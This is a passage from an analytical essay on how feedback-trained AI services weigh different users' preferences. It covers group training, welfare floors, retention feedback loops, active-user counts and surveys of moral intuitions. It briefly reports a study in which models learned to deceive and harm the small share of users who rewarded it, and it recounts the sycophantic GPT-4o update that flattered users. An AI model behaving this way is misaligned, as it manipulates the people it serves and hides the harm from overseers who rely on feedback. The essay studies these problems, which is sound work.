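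The groupwise method picked its own pairs while Nash learning received random ones, so part of the groupwise method's lead could have come from more informative comparisons. With random pairs, its distortion on coffee was still 1.09. It also kept its advantage when the simulated choices were noisy, although the untrained mixture did slightly better on coffee when the choices were very noisy and the pairs were random.

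The researchers chose the groups partly because their tastes differed from everybody else's, and they had explored the coffee data beforehand. Both probably make the gain larger than it would be for an ordinary list of groups. The researchers did not compare their method with other methods that use group membership. The ratios would be closer to 1 if the lowest-rated coffee were worth more than zero.

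Serving groups differently removes conflicts between groups but not within them. In the coffee study, women who like different coffees still have to share a mixture unless another characteristic separates them. Brodkey and colleagues compare a group's result with giving each member their favourite, and divide the remaining shortfall into a part due to disagreement among members and a part due to the KL limit.

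Good results for every group don't guarantee a good result for the whole population, either. Suppose the population consists of three equal parts, and everyone gets 1 from response A and 0 from response B. One group contains the first and second parts, and another contains the second and third. If a service gives A only to the second part, each group gets half of what it could have, but the whole population gets only a third, because the second part counts in both groups. A developer can prevent this by adding the whole population as another group, as both of these studies did.

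### Limits on harm when people must share a decision

A transplant system needs one rule for deciding who gets a kidney, whereas a café can give each customer a different coffee. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied decisions that need a single rule, using data from people who had chosen between two kidney patients, two recipients of donated food, two groups of potential victims in trolley problems, or two chatbot responses.

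They described every option by a list of features, such as a patient's years on the waiting list, and estimated how much each person cared about each feature. They could then calculate how often a model trained with a given rule would pick each option, and what those choices would be worth to each person. Zero is again the welfare from a random choice, so people count as harmed if they would have preferred a random choice to the model's.

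The total rule gives the highest total by definition. How far pooled training falls short of that total depends on how consistently people choose. If everyone is completely consistent and labels every question equally often, pooled training gives each person the same welfare as picking a person at random for each question and following their choice. The table shows how much of the best total this random procedure loses and how well the estimated preferences predicted held-out choices.

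| Data | Loss compared with the total rule | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The losses are large but far from the worst case. In theory, the random procedure can lose nearly everything if a few people care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose, but these data had no such pattern. People mostly agreed about which features should count in a patient's or a recipient's favour and differed in how much weight to give them. In trolley problems and chatbot responses, they disagreed more about whether a feature should count for or against an option.

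The calculation assumes that the finished model picks each option about as often as the reward model predicts people would. A language model trained with a low KL penalty would pick the majority's option almost every time. That could reduce the loss when everyone cares equally, but increase it when the minority cares much more.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also looked at the welfare of each of the 2,387 annotators who had compared the chatbot responses. Some were worse off than with a coin flip under pooled training, the random procedure and even the total rule. The researchers then maximised the total while requiring that nobody's welfare fall below a chosen floor. The solution works like the total rule with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below the floor. It kept everyone above the floor, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of that drop came from a small number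 of people.

A case with one question shows why a few people can lower the total so much. Nine people prefer y to z by 1, and the model always gives y. Each is 0.5 better off than if a coin flip chose the answer, for a total of 4.5. A tenth person, who prefers z by 1, then joins. The table shows what happens to the total.

| Rule | How often the model gives y | Each of the nine | The newcomer | Total |
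|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total rule, no floor | 100% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| Floor of −0.1 | 60% | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Floor of 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a floor of zero, a single new user removes the whole benefit for everyone else. Adding users can therefore make the total much worse under a rule meant to protect them. Wojtowicz and colleagues found the same effect in their data, where everyone else gained when they removed a person whose floor was binding.

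In practice, a floor usually lowers the total less than in this example, because it applies to a person's average over many questions. A model can favour the newcomer on questions that matter a great deal to them and little to the rest. The researchers also propose a softer limit, under which people accept a personal loss if the average gain is large enough compared with it. Another option is to set everyone's floor at the highest minimum that any model could achieve, then maximise the total among the models that meet it. This satisfies the minimum rule without ignoring people above the minimum.

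The experiments set a floor for each individual's welfare. The same mathematics allows a floor for a group's average welfare instead, but this is a weaker guarantee. If nine members of a group gain 1 each and the tenth loses 5, the average gain is still 0.4, so a floor of zero would not prevent the tenth member's loss.

The results for individuals are less certain than the totals. The researchers estimated how much each person's presence affects everyone else, separately on two random halves of the data. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90 for kidney allocation, but only 0.39 for chatbot responses and 0.08 for trolley problems. It would be hard to say with confidence which annotators a floor protects, or whose protection makes others worse off. Replacing the simple model of preferences with one that let the value of each feature rise or level off changed the total by at most 4%.

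### Harm that feedback does not reveal

All of these methods assume that people's choices show what is good for them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when that assumption fails for some users. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, a small share of whom gave positive feedback on behaviour that harmed them. Even when this share was 2%, the models behaved harmfully towards those users and appropriately towards the others.

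Such harm would barely lower the average, even if welfare were measured correctly. If 98% of users get 1 and 2% get −1, the average is 0.96. A minimum rule or a floor would detect the harm, but only if welfare were measured by something other than feedback, because the harmed users in these simulations gave good ratings. Letting a model treat users differently doesn't help either, since the models in this experiment caused harm by telling users apart.

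## Systems whose users come and go

The experiments on aggregation rules kept the set of users fixed. In a deployed service, people join and leave, partly because of how well the current model serves them, and the developer trains the next model on feedback from those who remain. If the people it serves badly tend to leave, each new model fits the remaining users better and the departed ones worse. Average satisfaction among current users then rises, partly because the unhappy users who left are no longer counted.

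### A group that disappears in three rounds

In a hypothetical service with 1,000 users, 600 want short answers and 400 want long ones. An answer is worth 1 to a user if it has the length they want and 0 otherwise. The developer can't tell the groups apart. In each round, every user makes one comparison and picks the length they prefer. The developer fits one reward model to all the comparisons and uses it to train a language model, with a KL penalty λ of 0.5. Training starts each round from the same model, which gives short and long answers equally often. Each user then stays with a probability equal to the share of answers that had the length they want, and nobody new joins.

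Short answers win 60% of the comparisons in the first round, so the reward model scores them log(600/400), or 0.41, higher. Dividing by λ gives 0.81, so the trained model gives short answers at odds of e^0.81, or 2.25 to 1, which is 69% of the time. About 415 of the 600 users who prefer short answers stay, but only about 123 of the other 400 do.

| Round | Want short answers | Want long answers | Short answers given | Total utility | Average, current users | Average, original 1,000 people |
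|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 69% | 538 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 415 | 123 | 92% | 392 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 382 | 10 | 99.9% | 382 | 0.97 | 0.38 |

After the third round, no users who want long answers are left. Average utility among current users has risen from 0.54 to 0.97, but total utility has fallen by 29%. The average in the last column, which includes people who have left at a utility of zero, also falls.

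Each round cubes the ratio between the groups, from 1.5 to 3.4 to 38. The odds of a short answer are the square of the ratio, and once dissatisfied users leave, the new ratio is the old one multiplied by those odds. For other values of λ the exponent is 1 + 1/λ, so in this example any majority grows, however small. A split of 51 to 49 becomes about 59 to 41 within two rounds and then changes much as in the table. A service that knew which length each user wanted would have kept all 1,000.

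### The first model of the loop

Before chat assistants were common, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, described this loop for services such as speech recognition, which makes more mistakes with minority accents. In their model the size of a group changes from one round to the next by

n(next) = n(now) · ρ(loss) + b,

where the loss is the group's average error, ρ is the share of users who stay at that loss, and b is the number of newcomers. In every round the developer trains a model to minimise average loss over current users. The researchers asked whether two groups of equal size, equally well served, would remain so.

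In the simplest case, a balance between two groups of users is unstable. One group's ideal output is −1 and the other's is 1, the loss is the squared distance from the ideal, and a share e^(−loss) of each group stays each round. When the groups are equal, the best single output is 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and 37% stay. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the output moves towards its ideal, which lowers its loss and raises the other group's. By this formula, a small imbalance grows by a factor of 3/e (about 1.10) every round, until the service fits one group and loses nearly everybody in the other.

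This result depends on how readily people leave. If the share who stay were e^(−1.5 × loss), only 22% of users would stay when the groups are balanced, and a small imbalance would shrink to 0.89 times its size each round. Most users in any round would then be newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from both groups and restore the balance.

When the loss is plain distance instead of squared distance, no retention curve gives stability. The output that minimises average loss jumps to the larger group's ideal as soon as the groups differ in size. A language model trained with a low KL penalty behaves more like the plain-distance case, because it gives the majority's preferred response almost every time.

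Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that began with high accuracy for two groups, each of which gained 1,000 new users per round. In most runs, chance differences caused accuracy for one group to fall quickly after about 300 rounds.

Their remedy resembles the minimum rule but needs no information about who belongs to which group. The developer assumes only that no group is smaller than some share of users, say 20%. Training then minimises the worst average loss over every way of reweighting the data that could single out a group of that size. In practice the developer picks a threshold η and minimises the average of

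max(loss − η, 0)².

With a threshold of 0.4, losses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1 contribute 0, 0.01 and 0.36, so training concentrates on whoever has the highest losses. In the simulation, this kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%. The researchers acknowledge that careless or malicious data also produce high losses.

They tested the remedy with people by building autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in two dialects, which they call African-American English and Standard-American English. For each mix of dialects in the training data, they trained one system with ordinary averaging and one with the remedy. Then 1,000 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk each used one system to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and answered whether they would keep using the system.

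The researchers fed these answers into the formula to simulate how the user base would change. With the remedy, median satisfaction in the minority dialect was 4.0 instead of 3.7, and retention was 0.85 instead of 0.7. Both were slightly lower in the majority dialect. The higher retention would double the minority group's eventual size, because a group stops growing when departures equal arrivals, at a size of b/(1 − ρ). That is 3.3 times the number of newcomers per round at a retention of 0.7, and 6.7 times at 0.85.

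After a few minutes of use, participants in this experiment said whether they intended to leave, but none of them actually left a service. They typed tweets assigned to them, so they may not have spoken the dialect. The results support the claim that ordinary averaging serves a minority dialect worse, but they are weak evidence of how fast real users would leave.

### Fairness rules, competitors and misleading averages

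Using nearly the same formula, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) showed in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that a standard fairness rule often would not break the loop. Their central assumption is that when a group's share of users rises, decisions improve for that group and worsen for the other, and retention changes accordingly. If two growing groups start in the same ratio as their newcomers, and one has slightly higher retention, that group's share increases in every later round. The assumption holds in a wide class of cases where the developer minimises average loss and that same loss makes people leave.

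A fairness rule protects a group's share of users only if it equalises whatever makes people leave, and a developer may not know what that is. For instance, a bank's loan applicants may stay or leave depending on whether it approves them. If the bank equalises its rate of mistaken approvals but still rejects one group more often, that group will shrink. A system can also treat both groups equally and serve both badly.

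In both of these models, a person who leaves drops out. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) instead lets people switch to another provider. Each provider improves its model for its current users, and each group shifts its use towards the provider with the lowest loss for that group. In any stable outcome to which the system returns after a small disturbance, each group uses only one provider. Under mild assumptions, the outcome with the lowest total loss is also stable.

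Competition between two providers can reduce the total loss without minimizing it. In one example, three groups of equal size have ideal outputs of 0, 3 and 5. Each group's loss is the squared distance between its ideal and the output it gets, and the total counts each group once. A single provider does best with an output of 2.67, for a total loss of 12.7. With two providers, one can serve the group at 0 while the other serves the remaining two with an output of 4, which reduces the total to 2. But the groups at 0 and 3 might instead share a provider whose output is 1.5, while the other provider's output is 5, for a total of 4.5. This division also persists, because the group at 3 is closer to 1.5 than to 5 and has no reason to switch.

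The theorems require each group's loss to be a convex function of the model's parameters, which means roughly that it has a single valley. The losses of large neural networks are not convex, but Dean and colleagues still mention language models as a possible application, since one model might attract creative requests and another homework questions. Whether a small group benefits depends on whether some provider comes to specialise in it.

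*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) borrows a model from biology in which a group's share of users grows when the system is more accurate for that group than for others. The paper first considers a system that the developer trains once and never changes. The system's average accuracy never falls, because the users for whom it works badly become a smaller share of the total. Eventually only the group with the highest accuracy remains.

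The size of the effect is easy to calculate if each user stays with a probability equal to their accuracy. The new average is then

old average + (variance of accuracy between users) / (old average).

With half the users at 0.9 and half at 0.5, the average is 0.70 and the variance is 0.04, so the next average is 0.76. A developer comparing the two averages would think the product had improved, although the model hasn't changed.

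Retraining doesn't reliably prevent this. Saig and Rosenfeld find that even with unlimited data and computing, one group tends to take over, and any balance between groups is unstable. A stable balance becomes possible when data is limited or when the developer trains on a convenient substitute for accuracy. In their model, all groups that remain at equilibrium receive equal accuracy, so if an audit finds equal accuracy, the reason may be that other groups have already left.

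### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In these models, staying counts as a sign of good service. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025 gives reason to doubt that. The update combined changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI considered the clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it later concluded that they can favour agreeable answers.

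OpenAI tested several candidate versions of ChatGPT with users, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. The results of OpenAI's behaviour evaluations had generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it required before a launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

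Severe harm to a few people would barely have changed the trial's overall results, just as harm to 2% of users barely changed the overall results in the simulations of manipulation.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began reverting fully to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this earlier version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI chose it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

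OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback, and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It also promised users more ways to adjust ChatGPT's behaviour, since no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI said it would change its launch process by testing for sycophancy, giving hands-on testing more influence, and sometimes running an additional trial with volunteers. It also committed to blocking launches over problems of behaviour or personality, even when user trials have good results.

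That last commitment is probably the most important, because it allows a judgment about harm to override an average. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate click, but it has the retention problem. If OpenAI measures it only among people who still use ChatGPT, the result excludes those who left in disgust.

### Which users were worse served

Neither of OpenAI's accounts breaks down the effects of the update by type of user. The published figures also don't show whether the people who complained differed from those who liked HH in the trial, or whether people enjoyed the flattery at first and tired of it later.

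Evidence of serious harm covers a longer period than the few days of the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Some people affected in the spring and summer of 2025 returned daily for many hours, so frequent return can accompany severe harm. But reporters find cases by looking for them, so the count can't be used to estimate how common such crises are, and it can't be attributed to HH.

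In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. It later analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. Out of 800 million weekly users, those shares are 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures cover people who show these signs for any reason, and they come from a different model. Some mental health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

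Heavy use is also weak evidence that a service benefits its users. In research with OpenAI, the MIT Media Lab found that extended daily use was associated with worse wellbeing. The researchers caution that this is a correlation. Lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often, so the use may not have caused their distress. Either way, a developer can't treat rising use by a lonely or distressed person as evidence that the service is helping them.

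### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it had changed how it uses feedback, but did not describe the change. It wants people to accomplish what they came for, and says less time in the product is often a sign of success. However, it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it believes returning shows the product is useful.

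When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it described a router that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. The company trains the router continuously on signals that include how often users prefer a response, when they switch models, and whether answers are correct. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. People involved in the training told the newspaper that early versions trained heavily on such signals had improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

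OpenAI has also used feedback to find failures. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the company tested GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than with the previous model. A complaint used this way identifies a case to fix, regardless of how many other users approve. The method still depends on users noticing and reporting errors. These descriptions don't specify how much weight user signals carry in training or whether frequent raters count for more.

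### Counting active users

An active user is someone who uses a product at least once in a given period, usually a day, a week or a month. Companies set targets for their number of active users. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says OpenAI missed another target, a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

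Counting users adds one for each person, whether the service saves them from eviction or briefly amuses them. Service A counts as 10, while A+ and Z both count as 1,000, although each user in Z gains four times as much as most users in A+. The count is therefore a cruder measure than total utility. It would rank 1,001 users at 0.01 each above 1,000 users at 9 each, while even the total rule would rank them the other way.

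A count of users gives some information about benefit, since people seldom keep returning to something they find worthless. But it mainly shows that each person's perceived gain is above the level at which they would stop.

Training a system to increase the count has a further effect, which a short calculation makes visible. If a user returns with probability σ(u), where u now measures how much they like the service compared with not returning, then the expected number of returning users is the sum of σ(u) over everyone. A small improvement for one user raises that sum by the improvement multiplied by

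σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)).

This factor is 0.25 for an undecided user (u = 0) and 0.018 for a user at u = 4, who returns 98% of the time. The undecided user therefore has 14 times as much influence on the goal. A user at u = −4, who almost never returns, has as little influence as the one at u = 4.

A different problem is that average use per person can rise when light users leave. In a study of individual plans, OpenAI found that people sent roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in the first month. The increase could reflect growing usefulness, the loss of light users, or both. If half of a group sends two messages a day and the other half sends six, the average is four. If all the light users leave, the average rises by 50% to six, although nobody sends more than before. To interpret such a figure, one has to know whether it includes people who left.

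### The marginal user

Ivan Vendrov's essay *The Tyranny of the Marginal User* (2023) argues that popular software often gets worse because companies try to raise counts of this kind. His main example is the dating site OkCupid, which once let people write long profiles and search them in detail, but later moved towards quick swiping through photographs. He argues that a company that wants more daily users has little reason to improve the product for people who already use it every day. It gains more by attracting the marginal user, who is barely interested and will leave at the first difficulty. So the company removes whatever demands patience, including features its committed users valued.

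The argument has the same structure as the calculation with σ(u). In an invented example, a redesign makes a product much less useful to its 900 existing users and just good enough to attract 200 others.

| Design | Each of 900 existing users | Each of 200 others | Active users | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 9 | 0 (do not use it) | 900 | 8,100 |
| New | 5 | 0.1 | 1,100 | 4,520 |

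Active users rise by 22% while total utility falls by 44%. The existing users stay because a utility of 5 is still better than nothing, so the number of active users doesn't reflect their loss.

Vendrov argues from incentives and gives examples, but does not measure how much existing users lost. Companies also have reasons to resist the incentive. Subscribers can cancel, and Bloomberg reports that losing subscribers is a continuing challenge for OpenAI. A company that charges its most committed users more has a direct reason to keep them.

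The strongest reply is that some people may be absent because the product doesn't support their language or is too complicated for them, and a redesign can benefit them by far more than 0.1 each. If it brought in 10,000 people who gained 0.5 each, their total gain of 5,000 would exceed the existing users' loss of 3,600. Whether that justifies the redesign depends on whether many small gains can outweigh a few large losses, which is disputed. If the company can offer newcomers a simple version and keep the old one for everyone else, it can avoid the loss.

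The retention models and the marginal-user argument lead to opposite predictions. In the retention models, a developer who minimises average loss over current users will adapt the service to the people it already suits, as in the example with short and long answers. In the marginal-user argument, a developer who maximises the number of users will adapt it to people who are close to joining or leaving. Real companies do some of both, so neither argument alone is enough to predict which users will be worse off.

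OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o show how little we can decide by counting users. Some users found GPT-5 colder and felt that they had lost a friend, and by October 2025 the company was letting customers choose among personalities. In early 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and users protested again. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still used the model every day, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune estimates that this is about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the 0.1% refers to the 800 million weekly users of late 2025, it is 800,000 people.

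Neither number shows whether retiring the old model lowers total utility. One in every 1,000 users loses access to it. If that person's utility falls by 5, the others must gain more than 0.005 each on average to offset the loss, for instance through faster improvements to the remaining models. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because users' strong attachment to the old model could reflect a real benefit, the kind of dependence that worried OpenAI, or both.

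## Surveys of users' preferences and of intuitions about population size

Researchers have surveyed people about two things that usage figures don't show: how differently people value the same model, and whether they think small gains for many users make up for a large loss to a few. Separate lines of work study the first by collecting people's ratings of chatbot answers and the second by asking people to compare populations or groups in need.

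### How the choice of raters changes the winner

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. The sample included British and American groups that roughly matched each country's census. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a language model. Each then held about six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something important to them and two on something controversial where they live. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

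People agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers were important, rating each quality at 86 to 89 on average on a scale from 0 to 100. The importance of a model reflecting their values averaged only 54, with ratings spread over most of the scale. These general ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for preferring a particular answer.

The ranking of the models depended on who did the rating. Among American participants, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower than it did overall. One Llama model fell seven places in Asia, while Mistral-7B rose seven in Africa. The ranking also depended on the topic. Zephyr-7B did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. But some of these shifts may be due to chance. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 people, almost any of the top ten models could come first.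 All the regions outside Britain and the United States together had at most about 900 participants.

Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a few people choose a model for everybody. They repeatedly drew a small group, found the model it rated highest on average, and checked how the wider population had rated that model. Groups of 10 were more likely to pick a poorly rated model than groups of 100. Groups made up only of men tended to pick models that were worse for the American sample as a whole. Groups of 100 white Americans, however, picked models that were slightly better on average for that whole sample than those picked by representative groups of 100, but worse for non-white participants.

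No model was the favorite of most people. The most popular one among Americans had a 45% chance of receiving a participant's top rating when it appeared beside three others, compared with 25% if all four were equally popular. Its share would be lower against all 20 rivals at once. The models date from 2023 and were instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer, so the rankings are obsolete, but the variation in people's tastes is less likely to have changed.

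### Larger datasets, and disagreement that is only noise

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), from Meta, surveyed representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries. Their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models did. The study found that the usual ways of collecting comparisons fail to capture this variety because the candidate answers are too similar. Someone who wants a more traditional answer can't express that if neither candidate is traditional. They have to choose on other grounds or nearly at random, so a real difference in values looks like noise. The accompanying dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons in several languages.

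*PLURAL* (2026) is larger still, with about 500,000 preference examples representing people in 20 countries, but language models generated these examples from answers to an international values survey. Training on them reduced the gap between a model's values and a country's survey profile by up to 27.7% relative to strong baselines. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained models' answers more representative of their national values. The dataset therefore supports the claim that values differ between and within countries, but it adds no new choices by users.

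People may split evenly between two answers because they have different tastes, because the answers are nearly the same, or because they clicked carelessly. Asking the same people again would help to distinguish these causes.

Some PRISM participants happened to open with nearly the same message, which partly makes up for the lack of repeated questions. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked, in effect, whether God exists. People's preferences still differed within groups like this one, so differences in topic can't be the only explanation. Careless ratings could still explain some of the disagreement, as could the fact that participants didn't all see answers from the same models.

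*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) separates questions with one right answer from questions with several, and distinct answers from paraphrases. People may split evenly between "Paris is the capital" and "The capital is Paris", but nobody loses much whichever one a model gives. People may also split evenly over whether summer or autumn is the best season, in this case because their tastes differ. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. A widely used reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 where there was one right answer and at 0.57 where there were several. Whether the answers were paraphrases made almost no difference (0.63 against 0.64). The test is small and relies on three people's guesses about what others prefer, but it suggests that the reward model's errors were concentrated where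 tastes can differ.

Published data often make such checks impossible. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, at first gave only the mean of five annotators' scores. Five scores of 3 have the same mean as scores of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. A later release includes the individual scores.

### Total against average

In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked Americans to judge imaginary populations in nine online experiments. The paper gives a total of 5,776 participants, but its recruitment figures add up to 4,776 people, of whom 4,191 remained after exclusions. In most experiments, happiness ran from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss), with 0 as neutral.

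One experiment kept average happiness fixed and varied the size of the population. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the larger population. The mean was 5.1 for a choice between 1,000 and 10,000 equally happy people, whereas someone who judged populations only by average happiness would have answered 4. For one billion against ten billion, though, the mean was 3.7, slightly in favour of the smaller population. The researchers had told participants to assume there was no overcrowding or shortage of resources, and had excluded anyone who rejected this, but comments showed that some participants still worried about crowding.

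Another experiment kept the total fixed at 240,000. Participants clearly preferred 4,000 people at 60 to 6,000 people at 40, with a mean of 2.4. Someone who followed the total rule would have been indifferent.

A third experiment made the two rules conflict. Participants compared 1,000 people at a happiness level of 100 with a larger, less happy population. The researchers told half of the participants to answer quickly and the other half to reflect.

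| Larger population | Its total, as a multiple of the smaller one's | Mean answer, quick | Mean answer, reflective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 90 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 70 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 50 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 million at 50 | 500 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 500,000 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

Participants accepted a fall in happiness from 100 to 90 in return for a hundred times as many people, were roughly undecided about a fall to 70, and rejected a fall to 50 even with a million times as many people. Caviola and colleagues infer that most people would also reject Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, although they did not test lives barely above zero.

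The last experiment tested mere addition. Participants chose between 1,000 people at happiness level 100 and the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at level 10, who lived too far away for the groups ever to meet. Participants tended to prefer the smaller population, which is also better under the average rule. When the first 1,000 people were at −100, participants tended to prefer adding another 1,000 at −90, which raises the average by creating 1,000 people in extreme suffering. But when the researchers asked in general whether it is good for unhappy people to come into existence if they are less unhappy than the average, participants said it was bad.

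Participants' answers varied considerably around these means. When the added people were at 10 or −10, 40% of participants gave the most extreme answer in favour of the average, and 7% gave the most extreme answer in favour of the total.

### Where people put the neutral level

The researchers defined zero themselves, and in the experiment with quick and reflective answers, they excluded 159 of 622 recruits for misunderstanding the definition. Most of the 159 thought that a person at zero would be extremely unhappy.

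In three other experiments, participants said what share of a population must be happy for its existence to be better than its non-existence. When the happiness was like falling in love and the suffering like torture, the mean answer was 76%. When both were mild and equally intense, the mean was 62%, although the most common answer was 51%. If mild happiness counts as +1 and mild suffering as −1, a population that is 62% happy has an average of 0.24, so participants on average wanted a clear surplus of happiness before calling the population worthwhile.

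This could mean that people apply a critical level above zero or give suffering extra weight, but neither explanation fits the experiments in which participants rated adding one person to a world. They rated adding someone at zero as very slightly good (4.2 on a scale where 4 is neutral), whereas a critical level above zero would make it bad. They also judged adding a person at −100 to be about as bad as adding one at +100 was good, which contradicts extra weight for suffering.

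The wording of the question may explain the conflict. In a public review commissioned by The Unjournal and summarised by Reinstein, Stijn Bruers points out that the researchers asked when a world becomes "overall positive". If they had asked when it becomes overall negative, people might have demanded a clear majority of unhappy lives. People could then weigh happiness and suffering equally and still call a range of mixed populations neither good nor bad.

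People's answers change even more when they are asked about an action. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a result from Caviola and colleagues on when people would push a button to create a new world. On average, people wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one, compared with 1.5 to 3 when they only judged whether a world was good. The centre is an advocacy group with a position on this question, but Caviola and colleagues also mention preliminary studies in which questions about action produced higher ratios.

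### Other studies and criticisms

Caviola and colleagues summarise earlier work by the economist Dean Spears that found similar results. In 2017, his participants valued both larger populations and higher average incomes. In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (2019), Spears asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought the child's future happiness and suffering were both morally relevant, and 15% thought only the suffering was.

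There is less evidence from later studies. Schönegger and Grodeck (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour*, had 600 people endorse general principles about populations and then judge specific cases, to study what people do when their principles and judgments conflict. Reinstein searched for work following up on Caviola and colleagues and found none. In the original project, a second experiment with a different recruitment service and design replicated the result about adding one person.

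The second reviewer, writing anonymously in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), doubts that the answers are moral intuitions at all, because participants had never chosen between populations and may have given whatever answer seemed socially appropriate. In the experiment with equal totals, only 47% recognised that the totals were equal. The reviewer also objects to the phrase "people believe", because the average of many different moral positions may be nobody's position. These are serious objections to inferring an exact exchange rate from the data, but they are weaker objections to comparing versions of a question, since the same confusions should affect each version.

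### Many small claims against a few large ones

For services whose users exist anyway, judgments about helping a fixed set of people are more relevant than judgments about creating new people. Kneer and Viehoff's *Partial Aggregation* reports three experiments with 383 people, which found widespread support for the pattern that Voorhoeve's rule describes, in which enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death but no number of brief migraines can.

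They also tested two versions of such a rule on Kamm's sore-throat case. In one version, the two dying people's equal claims cancel out and the sore throat breaks the tie. In the other, the sore throat doesn't count when lives are at stake. Participants' judgments supported the second version about as firmly as they supported the basic pattern.

The evidence gave less support to Voorhoeve's explanation, that the pattern follows from how far people may put themselves before a stranger. If this explained ordinary judgments, people who allow more self-protection should also let more kinds of harm count. Kneer and Viehoff found no significant correlation between the two. Voorhoeve's argument could still be a good justification for the rule, even if it doesn't describe how people arrive at their judgments.

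Applying these findings to an AI service assumes that people would judge smaller stakes the same way. The participants were thinking about deaths and migraines, and might be more willing to add up gains and losses across people when the largest loss is a worse chatbot. A survey on AI systems would have to specify what each user gains or loses, because "satisfaction" could cover anything from legal help that prevents an eviction to a better joke.

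### What such answers can settle

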